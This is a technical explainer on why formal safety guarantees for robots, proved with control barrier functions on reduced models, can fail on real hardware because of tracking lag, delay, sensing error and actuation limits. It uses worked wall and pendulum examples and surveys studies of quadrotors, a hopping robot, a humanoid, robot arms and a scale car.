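# When formal safety guarantees fail to transfer from a reduced model to a deployed robot: delay, sensing error and actuation limits

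## What a robot safety guarantee says and what it assumes

A robot safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a robot, as described by a particular set of equations, will never enter conditions its designers have ruled out. Examples include a drone leaving its permitted airspace, a car getting too close to the vehicle ahead, and a walking robot missing a foothold. Engineers call a robot with such a proof "provably safe", but the proof holds for the physical robot only so far as the robot moves the way the equations predict, which can't be established without measurement.

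"Safety" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Leslie Lamport introduced this meaning in 1977 for computer programs, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) applies it to machines. Safety means that bad things never happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A robot that never moves satisfies most safety properties but does nothing useful. A safety proof covers only the bad things that the designer specified.

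### Acceptable states and safe states

A robot's state, x, is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines what the model does next. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) uses thirteen for a quadrotor: three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity and three for rate of rotation. The input, u, is whatever the controller can choose, which for the quadrotor is the total thrust and the turning moments. The model relates the two by an equation of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes with no input and g describes how strongly each input affects that change.

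The designer then decides which states are acceptable. These states form the constraint set, which is usually described by a function h of the state that is zero or positive for acceptable states and negative for all others. For a robot facing a wall, the obvious choice is h = d, where d is the distance to the wall.

A robot can be in an acceptable state and still be unable to avoid a collision. For example, a robot that is one metre from a wall, moving towards it at 3 m/s and able to brake at 3 m/s², needs 1.5 m to stop. Its state belongs to the constraint set because it is not touching anything, but even with full braking it hits the wall about 0.4 seconds later. A safe set excludes such states. It is a set of acceptable states that the controller can keep the robot inside for all time. Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024), in *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems*, warn that the two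 sets generally differ, and they use this same example. Distance to the obstacle defines a constraint set, but it yields a safe set only if the input acts directly on the rate at which position changes.

Stronger brakes do not solve this problem. If the input is acceleration, d decreases at the robot's current speed, which the controller cannot choose. If the robot reaches d = 0 while still moving forward, no finite braking force can keep it from going further. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) makes the general point that a controller cannot enforce a condition on the first derivative of h where the input has no effect on that derivative, even with unlimited actuation. If the model instead treats velocity as the input, the controller can set it to zero at the wall, and plain distance defines a valid safe set. The two cases differ only in what the modeller chose as the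 input.

Where distance or angle alone will not do, the designer has to bring velocity into h. Cohen and colleagues work through a pendulum balanced upright. Take a limit of 45 degrees from vertical. The constraint is θ̄² − θ² ≥ 0, with θ the angle and θ̄ the limit, but for the safe set they use

h = θ̄² − θ² − ½(θ̇ + θ)²

where θ̇ is the rate at which the angle changes. At 40 degrees the constraint set includes the pendulum at any speed. The safe set includes it only if it is already swinging back, at somewhere between 11 and 69 degrees per second. Even a pendulum at rest at 40 degrees falls outside. With an unlimited motor a controller could certainly rescue it from there, so this safe set is smaller than it needs to be. That is a normal price for having a formula at all.

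### The barrier condition

The proof establishes forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. For a robot with a controller running, "provably safe" means that some safe set is forward invariant under the equations, so the guarantee covers only a robot that starts inside that set.

Checking every trajectory is impossible, but in the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that checking the boundary is enough. If h is not decreasing at any point where h = 0, then, given a mild smoothness condition, no trajectory can leave the safe set. The test is exact, but it makes a poor rule for a controller because it doesn't constrain the robot until it reaches the boundary. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which would prevent a robot from ever moving closer to a wall.

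Control barrier functions, which date in their present form from 2014, sit between these two. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

with α a positive constant in units of "per second". Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A function h is a control barrier function for a given model if, at every state, the controller has at least one available input that satisfies this inequality. Distance fails the test when the input is acceleration, because a robot moving fast near the wall has no such input.

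The reason the condition works takes three lines. Multiply h by e^(αt). The rate of change of the product is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the inequality makes zero or positive, so the product never drops below its starting value h(0). Rearranged, that gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

and if h(0) is not negative, h(t) never is either. The general theory allows any function of h that is zero at zero and strictly increasing in place of αh. The linear version is common in practice: Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, use it for drones and legged robots, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) adopts it for the same kind of controller.

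The current value of h is the barrier value. If it goes negative, the inequality requires h to rise, so any controller that can still satisfy the inequality steers the state back towards the safe set. Ames and colleagues consider this a practical benefit, because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of a set that it would never leave in theory. The barrier value can also go negative without an accident. If a designer sets h = d − 0.1, where d is the distance to the wall in metres, h turns negative when the robot comes within ten centimetres of the wall, before it makes contact.

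### The safety filter

The inequality restricts the input but does not pick one. A human pilot, a path planner or a neural network proposes a command, u_nom, and a safety filter corrects the proposal where necessary. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines such a filter as a supervisory scheme that monitors the system continuously and adjusts its planned actions to prevent catastrophic failures. With a control barrier function the correction is a small optimisation problem, which the filter solves afresh at each moment:

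minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the available inputs u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

For equations of the form given earlier, dh/dt is a constant plus a term proportional to u. The problem is then a quadratic program, which small computers can solve quickly. With one constraint and no limits on the input, the solution has an explicit formula. The filter changes the proposed command only if it violates the inequality, replacing it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

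Much of the method's appeal is that the proof barely depends on where u_nom comes from, so an engineer can put a filter behind a learned controller that nobody knows how to verify. The proof does need the optimisation problem to have a solution at every state in the safe set, and input limits can leave it without one. Cohen and colleagues develop most of their theory for unlimited inputs, and note that with limits their test for a control barrier function remains necessary but may no longer be sufficient.

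Two other ways to obtain a guarantee are common. The first is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, described in the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017). It works backwards from the failure states to find every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force a failure despite the best possible control. The remaining states form the safe set. In the second, engineers model the robot as a hybrid program, which combines discrete control decisions with differential equations for the motion, and use a theorem prover to check that no run of the program ends in a collision. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) does this for wheeled robots, and *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) does it for a self-driving vehicle's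 controller.

### Why designers use a reduced model

All three routes get harder as the model gets more detailed. The standard Hamilton–Jacobi computation works on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a two-variable state needs 10,000 points, while the quadrotor's thirteen-variable state needs 10²⁶. Control barrier functions don't need a grid, but someone still has to find h. For the pendulum, a person can find the extra velocity term by intuition or trial and error. Cohen and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the same for a robot with many interacting joints, whose equations may not be fully known.

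Designers prove safety on a reduced model, a simplified description of the robot that keeps only the quantities the safety condition needs. The simplest, called the single integrator, treats the robot as a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. The unicycle model adds a heading and suits wheeled robots. For their F-16 flight tests, Singletary and colleagues modeled the aircraft as a point mass with eight state variables, no wind and zero angle of attack. A full model includes more detail, such as masses and motor torques, but it too can differ from the machine.

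A second, more practical reason for using a reduced model is that many robots come with a good low-level controller that turns velocity commands into motor torques, and the buyer cannot inspect or easily change how it does so. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) treats a quadrotor as a point in the plane with two velocities as its inputs. The safety filter chooses the velocities, and the existing controller flies the quadrotor. The same method can then be used on very different robots. Molnar and colleagues applied theirs to a simulated Segway, a real drone and a real four-legged robot.

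*Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (2020) states that a barrier function on a purely kinematic model, which describes motion without forces, guarantees safety only at the kinematic level, not for the robot's full dynamics. The model gap is the difference between the motion the reduced model predicts and the motion of the full model or the physical robot.

### A robot and a wall

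A small example shows how little the ideal proof needs. A robot is at distance d from a wall and drives straight at it with speed v. The reduced model is the single integrator in one dimension, so the robot takes up its commanded speed at once and dd/dt = −v. Take h = d. The barrier condition becomes −v ≥ −αd, or

v ≤ αd.

With α = 2 per second, the robot may move at up to 2 m/s when it is one metre from the wall, 1 m/s at half a metre and 0.2 m/s at ten centimetres. The safety filter only has to send the lower of two speeds, the planner's command and 2d. Molnar and colleagues use the same rule in two dimensions, where it limits only the part of the velocity that points toward the obstacle.

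Suppose the planner always wants to go faster than the filter permits. The robot then drives at the limit the whole way, v = 2d, and the distance shrinks as d(t) = d(0)·e^(−2t). From a start at one metre:

| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.74 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
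| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The guarantee is only that the robot's distance from the wall falls to no less than 37 per cent of its value every half second, and so never reaches zero. This holds for any starting distance and any planner, including one that tries to hit the wall. A robot that starts one metre away could be two and a half millimetres from the wall after three seconds.

### What the proof assumed

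Every such theorem has the form "if the robot moves like this, it never hits the wall". Mitsch and colleagues note that formal verification can show that a model contains no errors of a given kind, but it cannot show whether the model is realistic. When an assumption fails on the physical robot, the "if" part is false, so the theorem is still true but does not apply, and the robot can hit the wall.

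The F-16 tests contain a mild case. One aim was to keep the load factor, the g-force on the pilot, between 0.2 and 4 g. In the reduced model the load factor follows its command with a simple lag that never overshoots, so keeping the command within the limits provably keeps the load factor within them too. In flight, the pilot pulled hard on the stick and the measured load factor exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, even though the command stayed within them. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to real actuators being much more complicated than the lag in the model, and suggest either adding a margin or using a better actuator model. They also report success on all 14 test points, which is fair for the altitude and airspace limits but generous for the load factor, because the aircraft left the set it had been proved to stay in. An excess of that size may matter little to a pilot,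 but a robot that overshoots by a few centimetres in front of a wall will hit it.

Theorists can weaken the conclusion to tolerate bounded errors, as in input-to-state safety, where the robot stays within a slightly enlarged safe set, and engineers can check a model against recordings by asking whether its reachable set, everything the model can do, contains what the robot did. The wall proof has no such allowance. It assumed all of the following, and a failure of any one can put the robot into the wall:

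- Exact tracking. The robot's speed equals the commanded speed at every instant. A robot with mass takes time to slow down, and meanwhile it exceeds 2d. When Molnar and colleagues simulated a robot with inertia, it avoided two obstacles with α at 0.1 or 0.2 per second and violated the safety condition at 0.5 and 1.
- No delay. The filter uses the distance as it is now, and its command takes effect now. At 2 m/s a robot covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second.
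- Continuous updating. The permitted speed falls smoothly as the robot approaches, whereas a digital controller computes a speed, holds it for a fixed interval and only then computes the next.
- Perfect sensing. If the sensor reads five centimetres too long, the filter still permits 0.1 m/s when the robot is already touching the wall.
- Unlimited braking. Driving at the limit requires a deceleration of α²d, which is 4 m/s² at one metre and 12 m/s² at three metres, more than the acceleration of gravity. Nothing in the reduced model rules that out.
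- Unchanged contact with the ground. The model has no wheels, so it cannot represent wheels that stop while the robot slides on. Legged robots add a further difficulty, because each footfall makes the velocity jump in an instant, and a condition on dh/dt does not constrain a jump.

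## Bounding the gap between the reduced model and the full robot

The wall proof assumed that the robot moves at exactly the commanded speed, which no robot with mass can do. The difference between commanded and actual motion is the tracking error. It is only one part of the model gap, but engineers can do more about it than about most other parts because it depends largely on a controller they can test. A proof on the reduced model can still hold despite tracking error, but the robot has to approach more slowly or stop further away.

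### The wall with a lag

Suppose the robot's speed v closes in on the commanded speed at a rate proportional to the remaining difference:

dv/dt = (v_cmd − v)/τ

The constant τ is the lag. After a sudden change in the command, the robot makes up 63 per cent of the difference in τ seconds. As before, the filter permits at most αd, where d is the distance to the wall, and the planner always asks for more, so the command is always αd. Since the distance falls at speed v, the two equations combine (with primes for rates of change) into

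τd″ + d′ + αd = 0

This is also the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. With enough friction, the weight creeps back to its rest position, and with too little, it swings past. Likewise, the robot always goes past the wall if ατ is above 1/4, but never reaches it if ατ is 1/4 or less and the robot starts within the filter's speed limit.

Take τ = 0.25 s and α = 2 per second, so that ατ is 0.5. If the robot starts one metre from the wall and approaches at 2 m/s, its distance from the wall is d = e^(−2t)·cos 2t. It reaches the wall after 0.79 seconds, still moving at 0.42 m/s. The equations don't model contact with the wall, so the solution continues 6.7 cm past it. The ideal robot, with the same filter and starting conditions, never reaches the wall. Lowering α to 1 reduces ατ to exactly 1/4 and removes the overshoot.

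| α (per second) | ατ | Speed at the wall (m/s) | Distance past the wall (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | never reaches it | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.40 | 19.1 |

In the α = 1 row, the distance to the wall follows d = e^(−2t), so the robot always moves at 2d, twice its commanded speed of d, yet it never touches the wall. The large tracking error does no harm here because it shrinks as fast as the distance does.

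Setting α = 1 does not keep the robot safe from every starting state either. If the robot starts one metre from the wall at 4 m/s, it goes 13.5 cm past it. As with the pendulum, any safe set for the lagging robot must therefore account for speed.

A simple bench test with a constant speed command would miss the problem at α = 2, because what matters is how well the robot tracks with the safety filter running. In the bench test, the tracking error shrinks at a rate of 1/τ = 4 per second, twice as fast as α, which looks fast enough. Near a wall, however, the command keeps falling and the robot's speed lags behind it. In the example, the tracking error grows from zero to 0.64 m/s within 0.4 seconds.

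### Projection, discrepancy and tracking error

Nobody can solve a real robot's equations by hand, so the argument has to work without a solution. According to the tutorial by Cohen and colleagues, Molnar and colleagues formalized the idea of pairing a barrier function for the reduced model with a second function that certifies tracking. The most general version so far is in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* by Cohen and colleagues.

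Two maps relate the full model to the reduced one. The projection π takes the full state x and keeps only the part that the reduced model uses as its state. The map ψ extracts from x the quantities that the reduced model uses as its input. The full quadrotor model has ten state variables, and its inputs are thrust and rotation rates. For this model, π keeps the two horizontal coordinates and ψ keeps the two horizontal velocities, which are part of the full model's state but serve as the reduced model's input.

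The motion of the full model, seen through the projection, is then

dy/dt = f(y) + g(y)ψ(x) + Δ

where y = π(x) is the reduced state, f and g belong to the reduced model, and Δ is the discrepancy. (Cohen and colleagues write d for it; Δ avoids a clash with the distance to the wall.) The discrepancy is whatever the reduced equations fail to explain even when one feeds them the robot's actual velocity. For the quadrotor it is zero, since horizontal position changes at the horizontal velocity by definition. All the trouble then sits in the tracking error, ψ(x) − κ(y), where κ(y) is the velocity that the filter commands.

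*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the discrepancy differently. It puts the commanded velocity into the reduced equations instead of the actual one, so the discrepancy includes the tracking error. Either definition works, but a bound on the discrepancy under one convention does not bound it under the other.

### Input-to-state safety

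Suppose that all one knows about the error is a limit: the robot's speed never exceeds its command by more than D. In the wall example the distance then satisfies

dd/dt ≥ −αd − D

At d = −D/α the right-hand side is zero, so the distance can't fall further. With α = 2 and D = 0.4 m/s, the robot can go at most 20 cm past the wall.

Under input-to-state safety, in the general definition that Lee and colleagues use, the robot stays for all time in the set where h + γ(D) ≥ 0. The function γ is zero when there is no error and grows with the largest error, D. This guarantee is weaker than ordinary safety, but a small error produces only a small violation. A guarantee that the robot will go at most 20 cm past the surface of a wall does not prevent a collision by itself, but the designer can use that bound to decide how far to move the boundary.

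One can also shrink the enlargement by making the filter stricter. The usual way is to add a term to the barrier condition, which for the wall turns the speed limit into

v_cmd ≤ αd − 1/ε

where ε is a second tuning parameter, and a smaller ε means more caution. With ε = 5 the filter takes 0.2 m/s off the permitted speed everywhere, so a robot that obeyed perfectly would come to rest 10 cm short. The worst case for D = 0.4 m/s falls from 20 cm past the wall to 10 cm. In general the enlargement is at most εD²/(4α).

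Real robots both lag and have steady speed errors, which makes α hard to choose. Lag requires a small α, but reducing α makes the effect of a steady speed error worse because D/α grows. At α = 1, the same 0.4 m/s error allows 40 cm.

### Carrying the guarantee across

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues handles both at once. Its main ingredient is a simulation function, V, a number that one computes from the full state. (The name comes from the idea of one system imitating another and has nothing to do with running a computer simulation.) V has to satisfy two inequalities:

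V ≥ ρ‖tracking error‖²

dV/dt ≤ −λV + ι

By the first, a small V means a small tracking error. By the second, V shrinks at rate λ until it reaches a floor of about ι/λ. The constant ι stands for the error that never goes away, such as a steady drift. Putting the two together, the squared tracking error at time t is at most

V(0)·e^(−λt)/ρ + ι/(λρ)

The next step is to combine V with the barrier function h from the reduced model:

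B = h − V/μ

Since V is never negative, B ≥ 0 implies h ≥ 0, so a robot that keeps B non-negative also satisfies the original constraint. The subtraction excludes the kind of state that caused trouble at the wall, because a robot close to an obstacle now counts as safe only if it is tracking well. A robot that is tracking badly has to be further away, and the constant μ sets how much further.

The filter must enforce a stricter barrier condition on the reduced model, with two extra terms:

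dh/dt ≥ −αh + (1/ε)‖L_g h‖² + (1/σ)‖∇h‖²

Here L_g h measures how strongly the command affects h, and ∇h is the gradient of h, which measures how strongly h changes with the reduced state. The first extra term pays for tracking error and the second for the discrepancy Δ. The theorem then has one main condition:

λ ≥ α + εμ/(4ρ)

If it holds, the robot never leaves the set where

B + (1/α)(σΔ²/4 + ι/μ) ≥ 0

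with Δ now standing for the largest discrepancy. The robot must also start in this set, with V small enough for the tracking controller to work. So the theorem protects an enlarged set, in the manner of input-to-state safety. If Δ and ι are both zero, the enlargement disappears and the robot keeps B ≥ 0 exactly.

λ is how fast the robot corrects its tracking error, and α is how fast the filter lets it approach the boundary. λ must exceed α by enough to cover the robot's existing tracking error.

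The proof is mostly bookkeeping. The rate of change of B contains what the filter enforces, a loss from tracking error, a loss from the discrepancy, and a gain of λV/μ because V is shrinking. The ε term absorbs the tracking loss, apart from a remainder of ε/4 times the squared error, which is at most εV/(4ρ). Some of the gain, αV/μ, goes on turning −αh into −αB. What remains is

(1/μ)(λ − α − εμ/(4ρ))·V

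and the main condition is precisely the requirement that this not be negative. The discrepancy and the constant ι leave fixed amounts that nothing cancels, σΔ²/4 and ι/μ. Those produce the enlargement.

For a given tracking controller, a designer can always meet the main condition by lowering α and ε. However, lowering either slows the robot near obstacles, and lowering α also increases the enlargement through the factor 1/α. Raising μ shrinks the part of the enlargement that comes from ι, but μ also appears in the main condition. σ is the only one of these parameters that does not appear in that condition, and reducing it makes the filter stricter.

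### The theorem applied to the wall

The lagging robot is simple enough for a full check. Keep α = 2 and τ = 0.25 s, the combination that failed, and add the ε term. The filter now allows 2d − 1/ε, so the robot settles at s = 1/(2ε) from the wall. With e for the tracking error, a suitable simulation function is

V = e² + 4(d − s)²

which shrinks at exactly λ = 4 per second, with ρ = 1 and ι = 0. There is no discrepancy, so the σ term can go. The main condition becomes 4 ≥ 2 + εμ/4, or μ ≤ 8/ε.

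With ε = 2, the resting point is 25 cm from the wall and μ can be 4. The robot starts one metre away at 2 m/s, where the filter permits only 1.5 m/s, so e = 0.5. That gives V = 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 and B = 1 − 2.5/4 = 0.375. B is positive, so the theorem applies to this starting state and the robot never reaches the wall.

The guarantee is sound but conservative. With this V, the smallest stand-off the theorem can certify from the same start is about 18 cm, but solving the equations directly shows that about 7 cm is enough. Another V might narrow the difference, though finding a good one takes much of the effort. A robot with dozens of joints has no exact solution to compare with, so the designer can't tell how much of the certified stand-off is unnecessary.

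In *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026) split the system into a slow part, on which the safety condition depends, and a fast part, such as the currents in the motors. The filter is designed on the slow part alone and must satisfy the ordinary barrier condition with a fixed margin η. For a given η, they derive a threshold for the lag, below which this filter keeps the whole system safe from a set of starting states. This set grows as the lag shrinks, and it approaches the reduced model's full safe set as the lag goes to zero.

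Their threshold is an explicit formula, so it can be applied directly to the wall example. Over the last metre, with α = 1 and τ = 0.25 s, it requires η to be just over 0.25 m/s. The robot would then stop a little more than 25 cm short, although the direct solution needs no stand-off. With α = 2, no value of η is enough, but the theorem of Cohen and colleagues certifies that case. Both results give only sufficient conditions, so a robot that fails one may still be safe.

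Di Gregorio and colleagues also simulated a two-joint arm whose motor currents lag behind the applied voltage. It kept clear of obstacles and joint limits when the lag was short and violated the constraints when the lag was long, under the same filter. In a second simulation, of a six-joint industrial arm, the lag was in the safety filter itself. The filter improved its answer step by step instead of solving the optimisation problem fully at each moment, and when it improved too slowly the arm again broke the constraints. A slow filter therefore has much the same effect as a slow motor. (A pure time delay, in which nothing happens at all for a while, behaves differently again and is the subject of the next section.)

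### A quadrotor and a hopping robot

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly round a cylindrical obstacle. The quadrotor entered the forbidden region with α = 2 but stayed out with α = 1 and α = 0.5. The tracking controller was the same in all three runs, so the pattern from the wall example also appears in a much more complicated model. They used ε = 20 and found that changing it made little difference.

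They then tested the filter on ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot that balances with flywheels. A person steered the robot by joystick towards a goal without regard for obstacles, and the filter corrected the velocity commands. With α = 0.4, the barrier value stayed positive throughout, even though the robot's velocity visibly differed from the commanded one. At that setting, a robot one metre from a flat wall could approach at no more than 0.4 m/s.

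The theorem may not explain this result, because it assumes full dynamics that vary smoothly, and a hopping robot's velocity jumps at every landing. Cohen and colleagues have a candidate for V from the design of the tracking controller, but they report no values of λ, ρ or ι for the main condition. They say they chose a relatively small α, 0.4, to satisfy that condition.

For robots whose tracking controller is a black box, they advise starting with very small α and ε and raising them until performance is adequate. This is sensible tuning, but it doesn't prove safety. The engineer can't determine λ without V, or the size of the enlarged set without a bound on Δ, and learns only that certain settings produced no violation in the runs tested. Raising the settings until performance is adequate also pushes them towards the limit of what works. Because of the factor 1/α, a very small α is not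 necessarily a safe starting point.

### A humanoid with the wrong mass in its model

The study by Lee and colleagues is the most informative test of this advice because it includes failures. Their robot, TOCABI, is a humanoid about 1.8 m tall with 33 joints. In the reduced model, every joint moves at exactly its commanded velocity. A filter corrects the commanded velocities, and a second controller computes the torques needed to follow them while keeping the robot upright.

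In simulation they made the robot's links 20 per cent heavier than the controller's model of them. Both hands then followed circles that would run into the torso. Without a filter the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso. Lee and colleagues counted the share of the original collisions that remained under each kind of filter, for values of α up to 50 per second:

| Filter | Share of collisions remaining |
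|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier condition on joint velocities | about half, at every α tested |
| Barrier condition on joint accelerations | about half on average |
| With the ε term, ε = 10 | none up to α = 30; some from α = 35 |
| With the ε term, ε = 20 or 30 | more than with ε = 10 |

In the first row, lowering α did not help, which is surprising after the quadrotor results. It should have helped if lag were the problem. A likely explanation is a steady error, such as the constant sag of an arm that is heavier than its model, which no choice of α removes. The ε term does act on this error, since it holds the robot back by a fixed amount. The results for the acceleration filter cover only α above 20, because at lower values the hands strayed too far from their circles for a fair comparison.

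The collisions at ε = 10 and high α instead occurred because the commanded velocities began to jitter near the boundary. The ordinary filter also jittered when α was 30 or higher, so the filter's own abruptness limits how large α can be.

The real robot already had a mismatch, since the controller's model assumed a mass of 96 kg and a scale showed 102 kg. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset guided the robot's hands to move paper cups past a small box, and deliberately steered the right hand towards the box. With ε = 30, the barrier value stayed at or above zero in all four approaches. With ε = 50, it fell below zero in all three approaches, and the modelled shapes of the hand and box overlapped by up to 8 cm.

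That overlap doesn't necessarily mean the hand hit the box. The box measured 10 by 10 by 6 cm, but the filter modelled it as a sphere of radius 11.5 cm. If the sphere was centred on the box, the corners were almost 4 cm inside it and the middle of the top face was 8.5 cm inside. The filter also modelled the hand as a sphere. These oversized shapes added a margin that the barrier value doesn't include. But an 8 cm violation of the modelled condition is a failure of the filter even if the hand didn't touch the box.

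The experiment shows that the filter worked on the robot at ε = 30 and failed every time at a moderately less cautious setting, ε = 50. It doesn't show where between these values the change occurs, and four approaches without a collision are weak evidence that ε = 30 is safe. The same setting did not prevent all collisions in simulation, though the robot test used a different task and had a smaller error in the mass. An engineer who wanted to use the filter on another humanoid would have to tune it again.

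### Computing the tracking error in advance

Tuning is unnecessary if one can calculate the worst tracking error beforehand. *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) does this by treating the two models as opponents in a pursuit game. The reduced model plans a path, and the full model chases it. The calculation assumes that the reduced model always makes the permitted move that is hardest to follow, and that wind and other disturbances always push the wrong way, within set limits. The tracking error bound is the largest distance that can open up between the two models if the full model pursues optimally.

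The calculation involves only the position of one model relative to the other, so it doesn't depend on the obstacles, and the designer does it only once. During operation, the robot enlarges every obstacle by the bound and plans as though the reduced model were exact. If the full robot can't keep up with the reduced model, the method still gives a bound, but one that grows with time.

Chen and colleagues applied this to a car with five state variables that follows a three-variable plan. The bound was 0.065 in the model's length units, on a course roughly one unit across. In simulations with random disturbances, the actual error stayed below 0.05, so the bound was reasonably tight. The calculation took about 23 hours on a desktop computer, using a grid of about 55 million points. They say five variables is about the limit for this technique, and they could handle a ten-variable quadrotor only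 because its equations split into pieces of at most four variables. The quadrotor's bound was 0.9 m, for planned speeds up to 0.5 m/s along each axis. The planner would have to enlarge every obstacle by 0.9 m on each side, so it would reject any gap narrower than 1.8 m.

The method also requires the special controller derived from the game to take over whenever the error nears the bound. Cohen and colleagues point out that they address the reverse problem, taking the tracking controller as given and choosing commands that it can follow. FaSTrack suits a team that controls the whole software stack, but is of little help to one that has bought a robot with a velocity interface. Its guarantee also applies only to the full model, not to a physical car or drone that differs from it. All of the paper's tests were simulations.

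### Learning how much to hold back

Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, object to a different part of the theory. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed that tracking error dies away completely, which, they write, "never holds in practice". Allowing for a permanent error with one fixed margin is possible, but it makes the robot equally cautious everywhere. They replace the fixed margin with one that depends on the robot's full state:

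dh/dt ≥ −αh + δ(x)

To find δ for the current state, a computer starts with δ = 0 and simulates the full model over a short horizon with the filter running. It finds the largest shortfall from the barrier condition, raises δ in proportion, and repeats the simulation. Where the robot will track well, δ stays at zero and the filter is no stricter than the ordinary one.

The paper's first example is essentially the wall example. A robot with a lag receives a constant command that drives it toward the boundary, and distance is the barrier function. The robot crossed the boundary with δ = 0, but not with a constant δ of 1 when it started within the set the theorem allows. In a two-dimensional example with several obstacles and a tracking rate λ below α, the ordinary filter failed, while the predictive filter kept the robot clear of the obstacles.

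On ARCHER, the repeated simulations gave only about five updates a second, too few to follow what happens within a single hop. Compton and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate δ from large numbers of parallel simulations. They randomly varied the robot's centre of mass during training, because the real robot is very sensitive to it, and penalised the network more for underestimating δ than for overestimating it. The network ran at 100 updates a second. Its estimate of δ rose while the robot was in the air, when the robot can't change its velocity, and dropped on landing.

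In the hardware comparison, the ordinary filter violated the safety condition several times on the way to the goal, while both predictive versions stayed safe for the whole trial. ARCHER had also stayed safe without prediction in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, but those used a different tracking controller, a low α and the ε term. Improving the tracker and improving the filter are partly interchangeable.

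The formal guarantee requires the exact δ for the true full model over all future time, but the network only estimates δ from a simulator over a limited horizon. The hardware result is good evidence that the method works on ARCHER, but the theorem does not cover it. A designer who wants a proof still has to bound the network's error, which may be no easier than bounding the tracking error.

### Parts of the robot that the model leaves out

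All of these methods constrain h, which depends only on what the projection keeps. If the projection discards something that can collide, no setting of α, ε or δ can guarantee that it won't, even with perfect tracking.

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter for robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The network commands only the position and orientation of the end of the arm, so the filter's reduced model contains only those. The filter surrounds the gripper with an ellipsoid and keeps it apart from ellipsoids around the obstacles. A separate controller decides how the other joints move to position the gripper. The filter has no information about the elbow, and Park and colleagues report occasional collisions involving the elbow and upper arm.

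The filter reduced collisions in simulation. The unfiltered arm touched an obstacle in 48.5 to 95 per cent of episodes, depending on the task and on whether the obstacles moved, compared with 6.5 to 45.5 per cent with the filter. These figures don't separate elbow collisions from other causes, such as poor estimates of where objects are. But perception errors can't explain all the collisions, because the arm still collided in 4 to 36 per cent of episodes with stationary obstacles when a comparison filter received the obstacle's true position from the simulator. Park and colleagues also simplified the separation test for the ellipsoids, and they describe the result as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

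Extending the model to the whole arm takes more than adding ellipsoids, because the filter can only change what it commands, and it doesn't command the elbow. Park and colleagues suggest either modeling the controller that does or moving the filter to the joint level. TOCABI's filter works at that level, with spheres and capsules around the robot's links and a separate constraint for each pair that might touch.

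## Delay and update rate

The lagging robot in the previous section began to respond as soon as its command changed. Real robots also have a delay before they respond, because a sensor has to take a reading, a computer has to process it, a link has to carry the command and a motor has to start acting on it. During this delay the robot follows an older command. A digital controller also holds each command until it has computed the next one. Both effects make the robot's speed depend on an out-of-date distance, but they have different limits and remedies. A controller that updates a thousand times a second can still be using measurements that are a quarter of a second old.

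### Where the time goes

*LACART* (Lopes, Shivam and Paiva, 2026) reports timings for a 1:43-scale racing car with a safety filter. An overhead camera films the track, and a program finds a coloured marker on the car. A network message carries the car's position and heading to the controller, which solves the filter's optimisation problem and sends the command to the car by Bluetooth.

| Stage | Mean time (ms) |
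|---|---|
| Capturing the image | 6.76 |
| Processing the image | 27.39 |
| Getting the state to the controller | 28.29 |
| Solving the optimisation problem | 7.49 |
| Sending the command | 4.34 |

The loop runs every 40 ms, but the stages add up to 74 ms, so at least some of them must overlap. The update interval is therefore a poor guide to the delay. Lopes and colleagues put the mean latency of the state estimate at 62.44 ms. At 1 m/s the car travels 6.24 cm in that time, more than half its length if it is a scaled-down ordinary car. They also warn against treating the mean as the worst case.

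The optimisation takes only about a tenth of the total delay, so even an instantaneous solver would leave about nine tenths of it. In simulation, their filter saved about 0.02 ms per step over an earlier one, which would make no visible difference in this loop.

Adding up stage averages is a poor way to find the delay. The figure of 62.44 ms is exactly the sum of the first three rows, which suggests that nobody timed that part of the loop as a whole. The sum may be too high. A message over a local network usually takes a few milliseconds at most, so much of the 28.29 ms could be time the controller spends waiting for the image processing, which the row above already counts. The sum may also be too low, because an event just after one image is not captured until the next, and because the table has no entry for the motor or the steering servo.

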